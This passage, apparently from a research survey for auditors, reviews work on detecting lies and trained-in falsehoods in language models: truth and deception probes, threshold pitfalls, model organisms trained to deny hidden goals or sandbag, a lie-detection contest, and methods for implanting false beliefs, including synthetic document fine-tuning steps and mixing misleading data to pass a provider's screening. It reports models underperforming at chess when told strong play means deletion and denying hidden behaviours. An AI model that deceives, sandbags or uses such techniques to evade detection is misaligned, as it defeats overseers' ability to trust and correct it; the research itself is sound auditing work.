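It is uncertain what truth probes measure. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on standard true and false statements and applied them to models' own answers. The scores predicted whether a model would retract an answer, and the paper suggests that such probes detect what the model believes, whether or not it is true, which would be useful to an auditor. But *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement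 is. In the dam example, 12 appeared in far more newspapers than 340, so a probe that tracks likelihood would score 12 higher even if the model believed the right figure. As a precaution, an auditor can score a range of tolls, including some that never appeared in print, and do the same for disasters where the model is known to reject a common but false figure.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

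By 2023, several researchers had noticed that probes of a model's internal activity answered factual questions slightly more accurately than the model itself. Some concluded that the models were lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation on GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On CREAK, a set of factual claims, GPT-J's own answers were right 50.4% of the time and a probe's were right 71.0%. The gap was smaller on science exam questions (84.1% to 88.6%) and below one point on general yes-or-no questions.

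They compared how much probability the model and the probe each gave to the correct answer, and sorted the disagreements into three kinds:

- In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- In heterogeneity, the model and the probe do well on different questions, so that one is often right where the other is unsure.
- In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.

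Most disagreements were of the first two kinds. Only CREAK produced a significant number of the third, and the probes also made many mistakes there. The probes' main advantage was better calibration, meaning that answers they gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Liu, Casper and colleagues kept the word "deception" because earlier papers had used it, and say they don't mean to imply intention.

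Their result is a bigger problem for auditors than they had reason to point out. GPT2-XL and GPT-J were base models, and nobody had trained them to hide anything about the subjects in these tests. None of the cases in the "deception" group was therefore a trained-in falsehood, and an auditor who treated a confident disagreement as proof of one would have been wrong every time.

In a more recent study, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small Qwen model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the model's own probabilities for "yes" and "no" separated them almost as well, at 0.89, so its knowledge was less hidden than its answers suggested. The model was so biased towards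 "yes" that "yes" always had the higher probability. Correcting this bias with a single number raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a version of the model about 13 times larger, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities shrank to 0.008.

Before training any probe, an auditor should look at the probabilities that the model gives to 12 and 340, among other figures, as its next words. If 340 comes a close second, the auditor hardly needs a probe to show that the model has some knowledge of it. If a probe marks 340 as true but the output probabilities show no sign of it, something between the stored fact and the answer is suppressing it. Villuri and colleagues call this second pattern concealment, but they tested logic puzzles and one-word answers, and their use of the term doesn't imply that anyone intended it.

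### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known deception probe in *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*. They trained it on pairs of examples that differed in whether the instructions called for honesty or deception. They then tested it on quite different behaviour, including a model's concealment of insider trading, and got AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999.

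A monitor also needs a threshold, usually set so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary, harmless replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues first reported that the probe caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive responses at that threshold. A later correction lowered the figure to 73.2%.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many lies when its threshold is strict. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified claims by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of falsifications with a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% with one that flagged 1%. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, whereas a strict threshold depends on the few innocent cases with the highest scores. If those cases score higher than most lies, the probe will miss most lies even though it ranks nearly all the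 other cases correctly.

The choice of innocent cases matters just as much. Casademunt and colleagues used the same method for their probes of censored Chinese models. They set the threshold so that a probe flagged 1% of 10,000 samples from Alpaca, the collection of everyday instructions mentioned earlier. A request for a recipe is very easy to recognize as innocent, but the auditor's innocent cases are false statements about disasters, and the probe may flag more than 1% of those.

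### Why a perfect score can mean nothing

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) showed that a probe's score may mean little. Frank collected 24 questions on subjects sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen and Tibet, and paired them with 24 controls on other subjects. In all nine open-weight models he tested, a linear probe separated the two groups with 100% accuracy at every layer he examined.

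He then trained the same kind of probe on Qwen3-8B to separate questions about food from questions about technology, and it also scored 100%. When he shuffled the political labels at random, leaving no real pattern to find, the probes still scored 100% from the third layer onwards.

This had to happen, because Frank measured accuracy on the same 48 questions that he had used to fit the probe. To reproduce the labels exactly, the weights have to satisfy 48 equations, one for each question:

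w · hᵢ = yᵢ, for i = 1, …, 48

where yᵢ is the label of question i. In Qwen3-8B there are 4,096 weights to choose. Forty-eight equations in 4,096 unknowns have infinitely many solutions as long as no question's activations are an exact combination of the others', which practically never happens. This is true for any labels at all. There are about 281 trillion ways to divide 48 questions into two groups, and a perfect probe exists for every one of them.

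Testing a probe on new questions shows whether it has merely fit its training labels, since weights fit to random labels should not predict the labels of other questions. When Frank tested on questions he had left out of the fitting, the accuracy of probes trained on shuffled labels dropped to about 50%, which is chance. He also held out whole topics, for instance by training on five subjects and testing on Tibet. At the best layer, accuracy in eight models was between 93.8% and 100%. He chose that layer after seeing the results, which inflates the accuracy for some of the models. GLM-4's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 78.8% when he averaged over a band of layers fixed in advance.

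The models do represent political sensitivity as something that Tiananmen and Tibet have in common. But Frank's probe detects a subject, not whether a statement about it is true or whether the model is being dishonest. The probe scored 99% on held-out topics in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, and nobody suspects Microsoft of censoring its model for Beijing. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, also distinguished the sensitive questions but never refused one in English. If an auditor found that a model had a special internal response to the builder of the Velmora dam, that would show only that the model recognises the builder.

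### Removing the direction

To find out whether this internal signal affects the answers, Frank tried to remove it. He averaged the activations for sensitive questions and for controls, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction v, scaled to length 1. While the model was answering, he changed its activations to

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

where α sets the strength. With α = 1 this removes exactly the part of h that lies along v. In Qwen3-8B, Frank used values from 2 to 20, which push the activations past zero and out the other side, so his "ablation" did more than remove the signal.

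Frank tried this on four models. Refusals disappeared, while removing unrelated directions, such as one for formality, changed refusal rates by at most 8.3 percentage points. Frank concludes that GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini simply answer once the direction is gone, but the human ratings support this only weakly. Raters judged 15 of 32 answers accurate before the intervention and 17 of 32 after it. Partly factual answers rose from five to seven, and evasive ones fell from six to four. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

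Qwen3-8B also stopped refusing, but it invented history. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign. Frank reports that it confabulated in 72% of its responses and was accurate in only 1%. The 72% seems to combine responses that described the wrong event (39%), gave the wrong date (20%) or drifted into generic text (14%).

Frank's explanation is that this model stores its knowledge of the events along the same direction as their sensitivity, so removing one damages the other. He also found that answers became less coherent at the highest intervention strength, so the strength may have contributed. Removing a direction associated with ordinary safety refusals produced no wrong events in the same model, which gives his explanation some support.

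In either case, the invented answers don't show that Qwen3-8B had never learned about Tiananmen. Similarly, if an auditor altered a model's activations and it gave a toll of 75 for the Velmora dam, the change might have broken the model's access to the true figure, 340. The intervention is informative mainly when it produces the true figure, because damaging a model is very unlikely to make it answer 340.

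### A much larger training set

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to improve probes with far more data. They set aside the question of intent and looked for knowing falsehoods, which they define as statements that the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for what a model believes:

- The conversation contains clear evidence, such as the result of a search.
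- The model gives a different answer once the researchers remove some pressure or incentive.
- The model has done well on training text that it could only have predicted by learning the fact.

By this definition, a true statement can count as a knowing falsehood. If training had implanted the figure 12 and the model answered 340, the true figure, to please a lawyer, it would be stating what it believed to be false. The definition is also ambiguous when knowledge is suppressed. Pretraining gave the dam model evidence for 340, but fine-tuning then rewarded it for answering 12, so the third criterion could support either figure.

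Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations. In most of them, the assistant first answers truthfully or deceptively, and the user then asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" The assistant replies yes or no, and the label depends on whether that reply is honest. Admitting to a lie counts as honest, which keeps the probe from reacting only to the earlier lie. Nearly all the labels rest on the first kind of evidence, because anyone can check them by reading the conversation. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

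They compared simple linear probes, averaged over six layers, with larger ones that combine information from many tokens and layers. To score a reply, they usually added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and supplied the answer themselves:

contrast = score with "Yes" − score with "No"

Subtracting one score from the other cancels anything in the conversation that raises both equally. The best probes achieved an AUROC of 0.987 in detecting AI agents pursuing a secret task, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions.

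Three further tests come closer to an auditor's work, because nobody could tell from the conversation alone whether the model was being dishonest.

In the first, the models answered the 90 censored questions from Casademunt and colleagues. All four types of probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model but the smallest. However, the researchers compared answers that a judge had rated almost certainly false with answers it had rated almost certainly true. A detector that flagged every false statement, including honest errors, would have done equally well, as in Casademunt and colleagues' test of self-judgment.

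The second test used multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers treated that answer as the model's belief, whether or not it was correct. They then added a hint pointing to either that answer or a different one, and asked the model whether it would have answered the same way without the hint. In Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the largest type of probe distinguished honest from dishonest claims almost perfectly. Of the three designs, this is the best for an auditor, because some of the model's consistent beliefs must have been mistaken and the test still counted them as honest. But the score combines mistaken beliefs with correct ones, so it doesn't give a false-positive rate for honest errors.

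For the third test, the researchers used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it. For five of them, probes separated false denials from true ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997. One model had learned to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only to enterprise customers. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model has a separate persona for free users, which in some sense believes the denial. Whatever the explanation, an auditor has to run a probe in the setting where the false answer appears.

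The probes did no better here than a simpler method. The researchers also asked each of the eight models whether it had been truthful, and measured how much more probable an admission was than a denial. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the largest type of probe. This fits the finding of Villuri and colleagues that much of what a probe detects is already in the output probabilities.

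Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that most of their training conversations are artificial and that false positives may be a problem in real use. They also note that a probe can be only as accurate as the model's beliefs, so training the probe on more data would not let it expose an implanted belief.

### Testing a probe on honest errors

Some controls check whether a probe's accuracy could come from the wording of the test statements. If every true statement in the auditor's collection gives a high death toll and every false one a low toll, a program that reads only the digits will classify them all correctly. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends training a simple classifier on the text alone and counting only what the probe achieves beyond it. When he tried this on well-known truth probes, the text classifier's accuracy on statements comparing two numbers was 0.97 to 0.99,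 which left almost no room for the probes to do better. But a text classifier trained on those statements and tested on Spanish–English translations scored 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97. Accuracy that carries over to a different subject is much better evidence that a probe has found something related to truth.

A subtler fault can make suppressed knowledge look like an implanted belief. If the auditor trains a truth probe only in situations where the model answers honestly, the true answer is always the same as the answer the model is supposed to give, and the probe may learn either one. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrated this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* by giving models a secret value of 0 or 1 and telling them to report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC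 of 0.019 on conversations with rivals, which means its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

In the dam example, a probe of the first kind could mark 12 as true only because the model has learned to answer 12. The auditor should therefore include cases in which the model has been told to misstate facts it knows, and label them by the facts. Jayabahu's models could read the secret value in their instructions, so his experiment doesn't prove that this works for facts stored in the weights. He also found that retraining the probe for each new prompt can show differences that don't exist. On the same conversations, one retrained probe scored 0.080 and a fixed probe scored 0.986. It is safer to fit the probe once, choose the layer and threshold, and change nothing before scoring the suspect answers.

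The control that matters most is a false-positive rate measured on honest errors. The auditor needs false answers on subjects where nobody had a motive to plant them, in the same form and language as the suspect ones, such as wrong death tolls for floods and mining accidents. They should come from the model under audit, and they fall into three groups that a probe may treat differently:

- guesses, which change when the auditor repeats the question
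- stable errors that match a false figure in published sources, where the true figure is hard to find
- stable errors where both the false figure and the true one were widely published.

Suppose the probe flags 30 of 200 guesses, 1 of 100 errors in the second group and 20 of 100 in the third. The overall rate is about 13%, but the Velmora answer is stable, so the relevant rate is either 1% or 20%, depending on how widely the inquiry's figure of 340 circulated. The groups also have to be large. If a probe flags none of 100 honest errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 honest errors with no flags.

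The third group is the hardest to collect and the most important, because a model may represent 340 as true and still repeat the more common figure. If the probe flags a fifth of these cases, a flag on the Velmora answer is weak evidence that anyone trained the model to give it.

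## Tests on models trained to lie

Auditors can use a collection of honest errors to measure how often a detector wrongly flags a model that wasn't trained to lie. To measure how often it correctly flags one that was, they need answers known to be trained-in falsehoods, and commercial models provide very few. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw. Because the researchers write the training data, they know which behaviour they inserted and can count how often a detector finds it.

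Researchers know what answer they trained the model to give, but not necessarily what it believes. If they fine-tune a model to put the Velmora toll at 12, it may still believe the toll was 340, or it may have come to believe it was 12. It may also just produce "12" after any question about the dam, without any internal sign that the figure is wrong.

### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers can't yet test deception detectors because they lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Research on animals shows that much misleading behaviour involves no such attempt. A stick insect's shape fools predators. A dog may learn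 that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude.

A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably resembles the dog. The training rewarded certain outputs without requiring the model to consider what Alice would believe. The model might even have learned that the right answer changes when Alice asks.

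Smith and colleagues suggest changing the circumstances to tell which kind of behaviour it is. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably repeating a habit. An experimenter could tell the Velmora model that the user has the official inquiry's report open. If the model answers 12 exactly as before, that suggests a reflex. If it starts to argue that the inquiry was unreliable, it is taking the user's knowledge into account, although a model that sincerely believed 12 might argue too.

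Prompted lies are no easier to label. In one MASK scenario, a secret service agent has a motive to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described the agent's posture and unflinching gaze, as a novelist would. This would count as a lie under MASK, though the model may have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to send such prompts, its answer was often an AI safety researcher.

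A prompt can also change what a model believes. After a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, an invitation to stop role-playing almost always worked. Smith and colleagues think the Qwen prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case Gemini was not lying when it called itself Qwen.

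An auditor looking for trained-in falsehoods doesn't need to show that the model lies strategically. If a developer deliberately trained a model to give the false answer 12, that answer is a trained-in falsehood even if the model gives it by reflex. The objection still matters because a reflex may leave none of the internal traces that a lie detector looks for, so a detector that finds nothing doesn't clear the developer.

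*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* (Africa and Pfau, 2026) offers some evidence that training can produce reflexes. In the last stage of its experiment on blog authors' gender, described earlier, a probe could still read the right gender from the model's activations in 74% of the 34 examples that taught the model the wrong one. The model was therefore mostly learning to contradict something it represented correctly, yet it lied no more on MASK than before. Africa and Pfau suggest that such a model may learn to pair a question with a false statement without treating the statement as deceptive.

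### Proving that a model believes otherwise

If a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, researchers can call a model's false answer a lie only after showing that the model believes something else. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that this requirement is circular, because showing what a model believes is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test lie detectors only on models whose lies some existing method can expose.

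The effect on a detector's score could be large. Suppose researchers train 100 models to hide the Velmora toll, and 90 of them still hold the true figure. Elicitation recovers the figure from 60 of those 90, so the researchers keep these 60 models and discard the rest. A new detector flags 54 of the 60, and they report that it catches 90% of lies. If it would have flagged only 6 of the 30 lying models they discarded, the true rate is 60 out of 90, or 67%.

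Earlier studies often did not show that their models believed the opposite of what they said. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them did. The researchers who built the password-locked models had checked only that the behaviour appeared. Taylor and colleagues, who built the sandbagging models Cedar and Oak, wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". A lie detector may find nothing in such a model because the model is not lying.

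Many of these organisms started from Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. In a summary of *Did you lie?*, Cooney and colleagues report that the ordinary version of this model falsely confessed on 17% to 27% of yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and similar matters. On one of the three sets of questions, two newer Qwen models falsely confessed at most 2.5% of the time.

Faulty answer keys cause a related problem. In one widely used test, models answer hard biology and security questions. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model gives it after the user announces a harmful purpose but answers the same question correctly without that announcement. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, it disagreed with the key on 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers, so some of the supposed lies may have been correct answers.

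### Thirteen models with a secret

Cooney and colleagues tried to build lying models whose beliefs they could check. They trained seven hidden behaviours into each of two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Thirteen of the fourteen combinations lied consistently enough to use. Some models treat the user as a woman, or as a man, but deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately fail mathematics questions in English, invent academic citations, or praise themselves over rival models, and deny doing so.

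The training took four main steps:

1. Cooney and colleagues wrote a system prompt describing the secret, when to act on it and how to deny it.
2. The original Qwen model answered about 2,000 questions under that prompt, along with some ordinary trivia.
3. A stronger model lightly edited the reasoning and answers to make them more consistent.
4. The researchers deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned Qwen on what remained, so that it would behave the same way without instructions.

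They kept only responses whose written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. However, they had trained the models on such reasoning, so the reasoning could have been a performance too. They also set tasks that depended on the hidden belief without asking about it. One was to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, where the grammar depends on whether the speaker is male or female. The organisms built on Qwen 3.5 used the gender they had learned in 60% of such tasks, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. An earlier team's organism, which was supposed to treat the user as a woman, had assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. The mathematics models reasoned about failing on purpose in 94% of unfamiliar problems.

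For comparison, Cooney and colleagues also prompted 31 open-weight models to lie about trivia. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and used 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. They then tested four detectors:

- **A probe on the reply.** It follows the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, described earlier.
- **A did-you-lie probe.** After the reply, the researchers ask the model whether it lied, and the probe reads the activations at its "yes" or "no".
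- **Unrelated questions.** The model answers 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie, and a classifier looks for a telltale pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
- **A judge.** GPT-5.5 Pro reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning, but not the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied.

The table shows balanced accuracy, for which chance is 0.5. The last column comes from a control experiment in which an untrained Qwen 3.5 27B received the gender secret in its system prompt. The judge's first figure covers the two original Qwen models, and the other figures in that column are medians.

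| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies | Gender secret in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Judge reading the reasoning | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 | 0.86–0.90 |

The three detectors that don't read the reasoning did far worse on trained lies. The control experiment gives evidence that training made lies harder to detect for only one of them, the did-you-lie probe, which worked on the gender secret when it came from a prompt but lost accuracy on trained secrets. The probe on the reply and the unrelated questions failed on the gender secret even when it came from a prompt, so the subject of the lie probably caused their failure. Cooney and colleagues ran this control for one secret on one model, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for other secrets or models.

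Part of the loss also came from the threshold. The probe on the reply had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so it usually scored them higher than honest answers, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold on everyday requests, and that threshold evidently didn't suit questions about secrets. If the scores for lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, the best possible threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. An auditor could recover some of the lost accuracy by setting the threshold on innocent answers about similar subjects.

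The judge's 0.82 is less impressive than it looks because the judge reads reasoning, and the researchers had discarded every response whose reasoning did not reveal the belief. Such a judge would have much less evidence from the Velmora model, because a developer who fine-tunes a model on several hundred short dialogues in which the answer is 12 does not need to include any reasoning about 340.

### What such detectors could be good for

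Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be useful as one tool among several, even if it responds to something merely associated with lying. The strong hope is that a detector can support confident claims about a model's beliefs whether or not the model is being honest, such as the claim that there is a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far from achievable.

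Even a detector as poor as the did-you-lie probe would have some use. Suppose it flags 40% of lies and 10% of honest answers, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.65. If an auditor had thought there was a 10% chance that an answer was a lie, a flag would raise this to about 31%, which would justify a closer look but not accusing the model of lying.

On prompted lies, all four detectors did better with more capable models (rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71), which could encourage the strong hope. But Cooney and colleagues have no such comparison for trained lies, because all their organisms came from two closely related models. They also did not train any organism to evade the detectors, as a developer trying to hide trained-in lies might.

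### Teaching a model to recognise lies

If probes miss trained lies, a detector may need to learn from more and better examples. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), a team that included Anthropic researchers, tried this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings that gave models a reason to lie. In one setting, the system prompt told a model that it would be shut down and deleted if it played chess too well, and the model then chose a poor move over a checkmate in two. In others, models agreed with a user's mistaken opinion or hid the real reason for an answer.

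They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer whether it contained a lie. They trained each detector on half the types of lie and tested it on all of them. On familiar types, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, hardly better than asking the model without fine-tuning. More varied training data didn't help.

Detectors mostly transferred between types of lying that resembled each other on the surface. A detector trained on models that denied having one ability also worked on models pretending to be bad at chess, but one trained on factual lies failed on role-play. An auditor who trains a detector on lies told by models playing press officers might therefore end up detecting the role rather than the lying.

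The labels were also a problem. Hopkins and colleagues first counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model had said under neutral conditions. GPT-5 then reviewed these labels with full information about each case and changed about a quarter of them. Many of the faulty labels came from tests of whether the model would agree with users. An unsure model may change its answer at random, and the first method counted every random change towards the user's opinion as a lie. Some of these answers were what this report calls guesses from a knowledge gap. The reviewed labels are uncertain too, since GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the category, and each category had at most ten cases.

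Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure. Two of them, which Smith and colleagues had already raised, are that some of the supposed lies were reflexes and that some prompts changed the model's beliefs. The third is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, earlier examples taught a model that a star marks the right option. It then chose a starred wrong answer and gave a plausible reason that didn't mention the star. If the part of the computation that writes the explanation has no information about the star's influence, the model is inventing a reason rather than hiding the real one. Training it to answer "yes, I lied" would then teach it to report something it cannot observe.

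Simply asking worked better in a large model, Qwen3-235B, which reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning. All the models did better when asked whether another AI had lied. However, GPT-5's instructions for labelling the data listed factually incorrect statements among the forms of lying, but excluded honest mistakes. A large model that is good at spotting false statements could therefore score well without using any information about what the speaker believed.

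### A benchmark and a contest

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) aims to cover many kinds of lie. According to Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, it contains 72,863 labelled examples from four open-weight models in seven datasets. It sorts lies by subject and by cause. The subject is either the outside world or the model itself, including its abilities and past actions. The cause is either something in the conversation, such as an instruction, or something the model learned in training.

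A trained falsehood about Velmora would be a lie about the world that the model learned in training. One of the benchmark's datasets comes close, using models fine-tuned to answer reading questions wrongly whenever the prompt contains a phrase on a certain theme. The test phrases were not in the training data, but Cooney and colleagues note that the models could still be reacting to the theme automatically. They report that probes and other common detectors scored near chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

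The benchmark led to a public contest in July 2026. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) invited teams to build detectors and test them on lies that nine other teams had prepared. As in *Liars' Bench*, a statement counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said, or showed that it knew, elsewhere. In one track, teams could use only conversations with the suspect model and a small judge model. In the other, they could also read the suspect's activations and output probabilities.

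EleutherAI (2026) led both tracks for most of the month. Its text-only method reached a mean AUROC of 0.926 on the public validation data, and access to the model's internals raised this only to 0.945. A team called SAIN overtook it on the last day with about 0.95 and 0.97. The organisers' three baseline probes averaged between 0.565 and 0.644, with the did-you-lie probe the weakest.

In EleutherAI's text-only method, the judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then reduced the reply to a list of claims and decided whether the reply was honest or deceptive. It decided twice, with the two options swapped the second time, in case their order influenced it. Its instructions were to call a reply deceptive if even one confident claim was false.

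This is fact-checking, as EleutherAI more or less acknowledges. It doesn't help an auditor who already knows that 12 is false, and it would flag every honest error that the judge noticed. Under the contest's definition, a model is honest when it states a falsehood it sincerely believes. Such cases must have been rare in the validation data, because a fact-checker could hardly have scored 0.926 otherwise. Many of the lies in the practice data were also absurd, such as the claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country.

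EleutherAI also showed how a judge model can appear to detect another model's beliefs. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each, and kept 60 that it always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. They then paired all 120 with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply was a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the other 60, but its wording couldn't reveal which.

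Three judge models nevertheless separated the two groups with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Knowing whether the small contest judge could answer a question predicted the right label better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. When the researchers compared only questions on which that judge's own knowledge was the same, it did no better than chance. The judge had apparently used its own knowledge to guess Gemma's, which often works because the two models learned from much of the same text.

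An auditor could use the same inference deliberately. If ten comparable models give the Velmora toll as 340, the suspect model's training data probably included that figure too. The inference is weakest where a developer has interfered, for example by removing every mention of the inquiry from the training data.

The contest gave little support to the idea of a general lie-detecting probe. EleutherAI later ran five of its probes on a wide range of datasets. Each did very well on some datasets but clearly scored lies as more honest than honest answers on at least one. EleutherAI's final method used a single probe, and only when the conversation involved software tools and the judge had found no claims to check.

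### Why censored models looked easier

These results are much worse than the earlier ones from censored Chinese models. The models that Casademunt and colleagues tested could often pick out their own false answers, and the probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained had AUROCs of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. The most certain reason for the difference is the labels. The detectors in those two studies only had to tell false answers from true ones, whereas Cooney and colleagues compared a false denial ("I don't know your gender") with a true one in almost the same words ("I don't know your age"). A detector that relies on facts cannot check either denial, because nobody can look up what a model knows about its user.

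The subject of the lies also matters because probes usually learn from statements about the world. Facts about Tiananmen appear in many training documents, whereas a model acquires a belief about the user's gender from a little fine-tuning. The reply probe failed on the prompted gender secret even though no training had hidden it, which also suggests that the subject matters. The Velmora toll is more like Tiananmen in this respect, so the poor results on secrets may make an auditor's prospects look worse than they are.

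The models also differed in how far they were trained to conceal their falsehoods. Cooney and colleagues trained their model organisms to deny their secrets under direct questioning. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the censorship training in Chinese models may be relatively weak and easy to bypass, and nothing indicates that it taught the models to defend their false answers when another model appears to have written them. The did-you-lie probe's drop from 0.85 on the prompted gender secret to 0.65 on trained lies fits this explanation. However, according to the DAIR.AI summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, an earlier Anthropic study found that models trained to lie could still identify their own lies in a separate conversation, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88.

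The tests on model organisms and censored models don't show whether a detector can tell trained-in falsehoods from honest errors, because the innocent answers in both were mostly true. A test for auditors would fine-tune a model to misstate some death tolls that it gave correctly in earlier testing, and would leave alone others that it already got wrong. The detector would then have to separate two groups of false figures on the same kind of subject and in the same wording, so fact-checking would not help.

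## Inserted falsehoods that the model comes to treat as true

Most of the methods described so far look for a gap between what a model states and what it represents as true. A developer can close that gap by training the model until it treats a false claim as true. Tests for concealed knowledge will then misclassify the trained-in falsehood as an honest error.

### Wrong answers in one subject

A little fine-tuning can make a model wrong about a single subject. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four commercial models on 1,500 questions and answers about geography, history, science, music and films. The 300 answers in one subject were misleading and the other 1,200 were accurate. The researchers repeated this with each subject as the misleading one, then tested every fine-tuned model on 100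 questions per subject. They counted a wrong answer only if the original model had answered the same question correctly, which it did about 97% of the time.

| Model | Wrong in the chosen subject (%) | Wrong in other subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 91.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 64.7 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.2 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45.3 | 4.4 |

Vaugrante and colleagues call these answers deceptive, but they did not test what the models believed. The models probably learned to answer wrongly whenever the subject came up, rather than acquiring a new belief about each test question, because a false answer about one country's capital doesn't teach a model any particular falsehood about another's. They probably still held many of the true answers. If so, this is suppressed knowledge, and elicitation might well recover it.

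The training also had side effects that an auditor could notice. The models became unusually terse. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave more toxic replies to provocative questions after fine-tuning on 100 misleading trivia answers. OpenAI's screening was less help, because its fine-tuning service tended to block data made up entirely of misleading ideological examples but let those examples through when they were mixed with accurate answers.

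### Training a model on an invented world

Synthetic document fine-tuning aims to change what the model believes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to teach models that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Their method has five steps:

1. **Describe the world.** The researchers write several paragraphs about a world in which professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F. The description includes reasons and consequences, so that the claim doesn't stand alone.
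2. **Plan the documents.** A language model lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, and then ideas for documents of each type.
3. **Write and revise them.** The model writes the documents, each about 500 tokens long, and then revises them to agree more closely with the description.
4. **Add ordinary text.** The researchers put a short tag in front of each synthetic document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these measures, the trained model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
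5. **Train the model.** It learns to predict the text of 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages, much as it would in pretraining.

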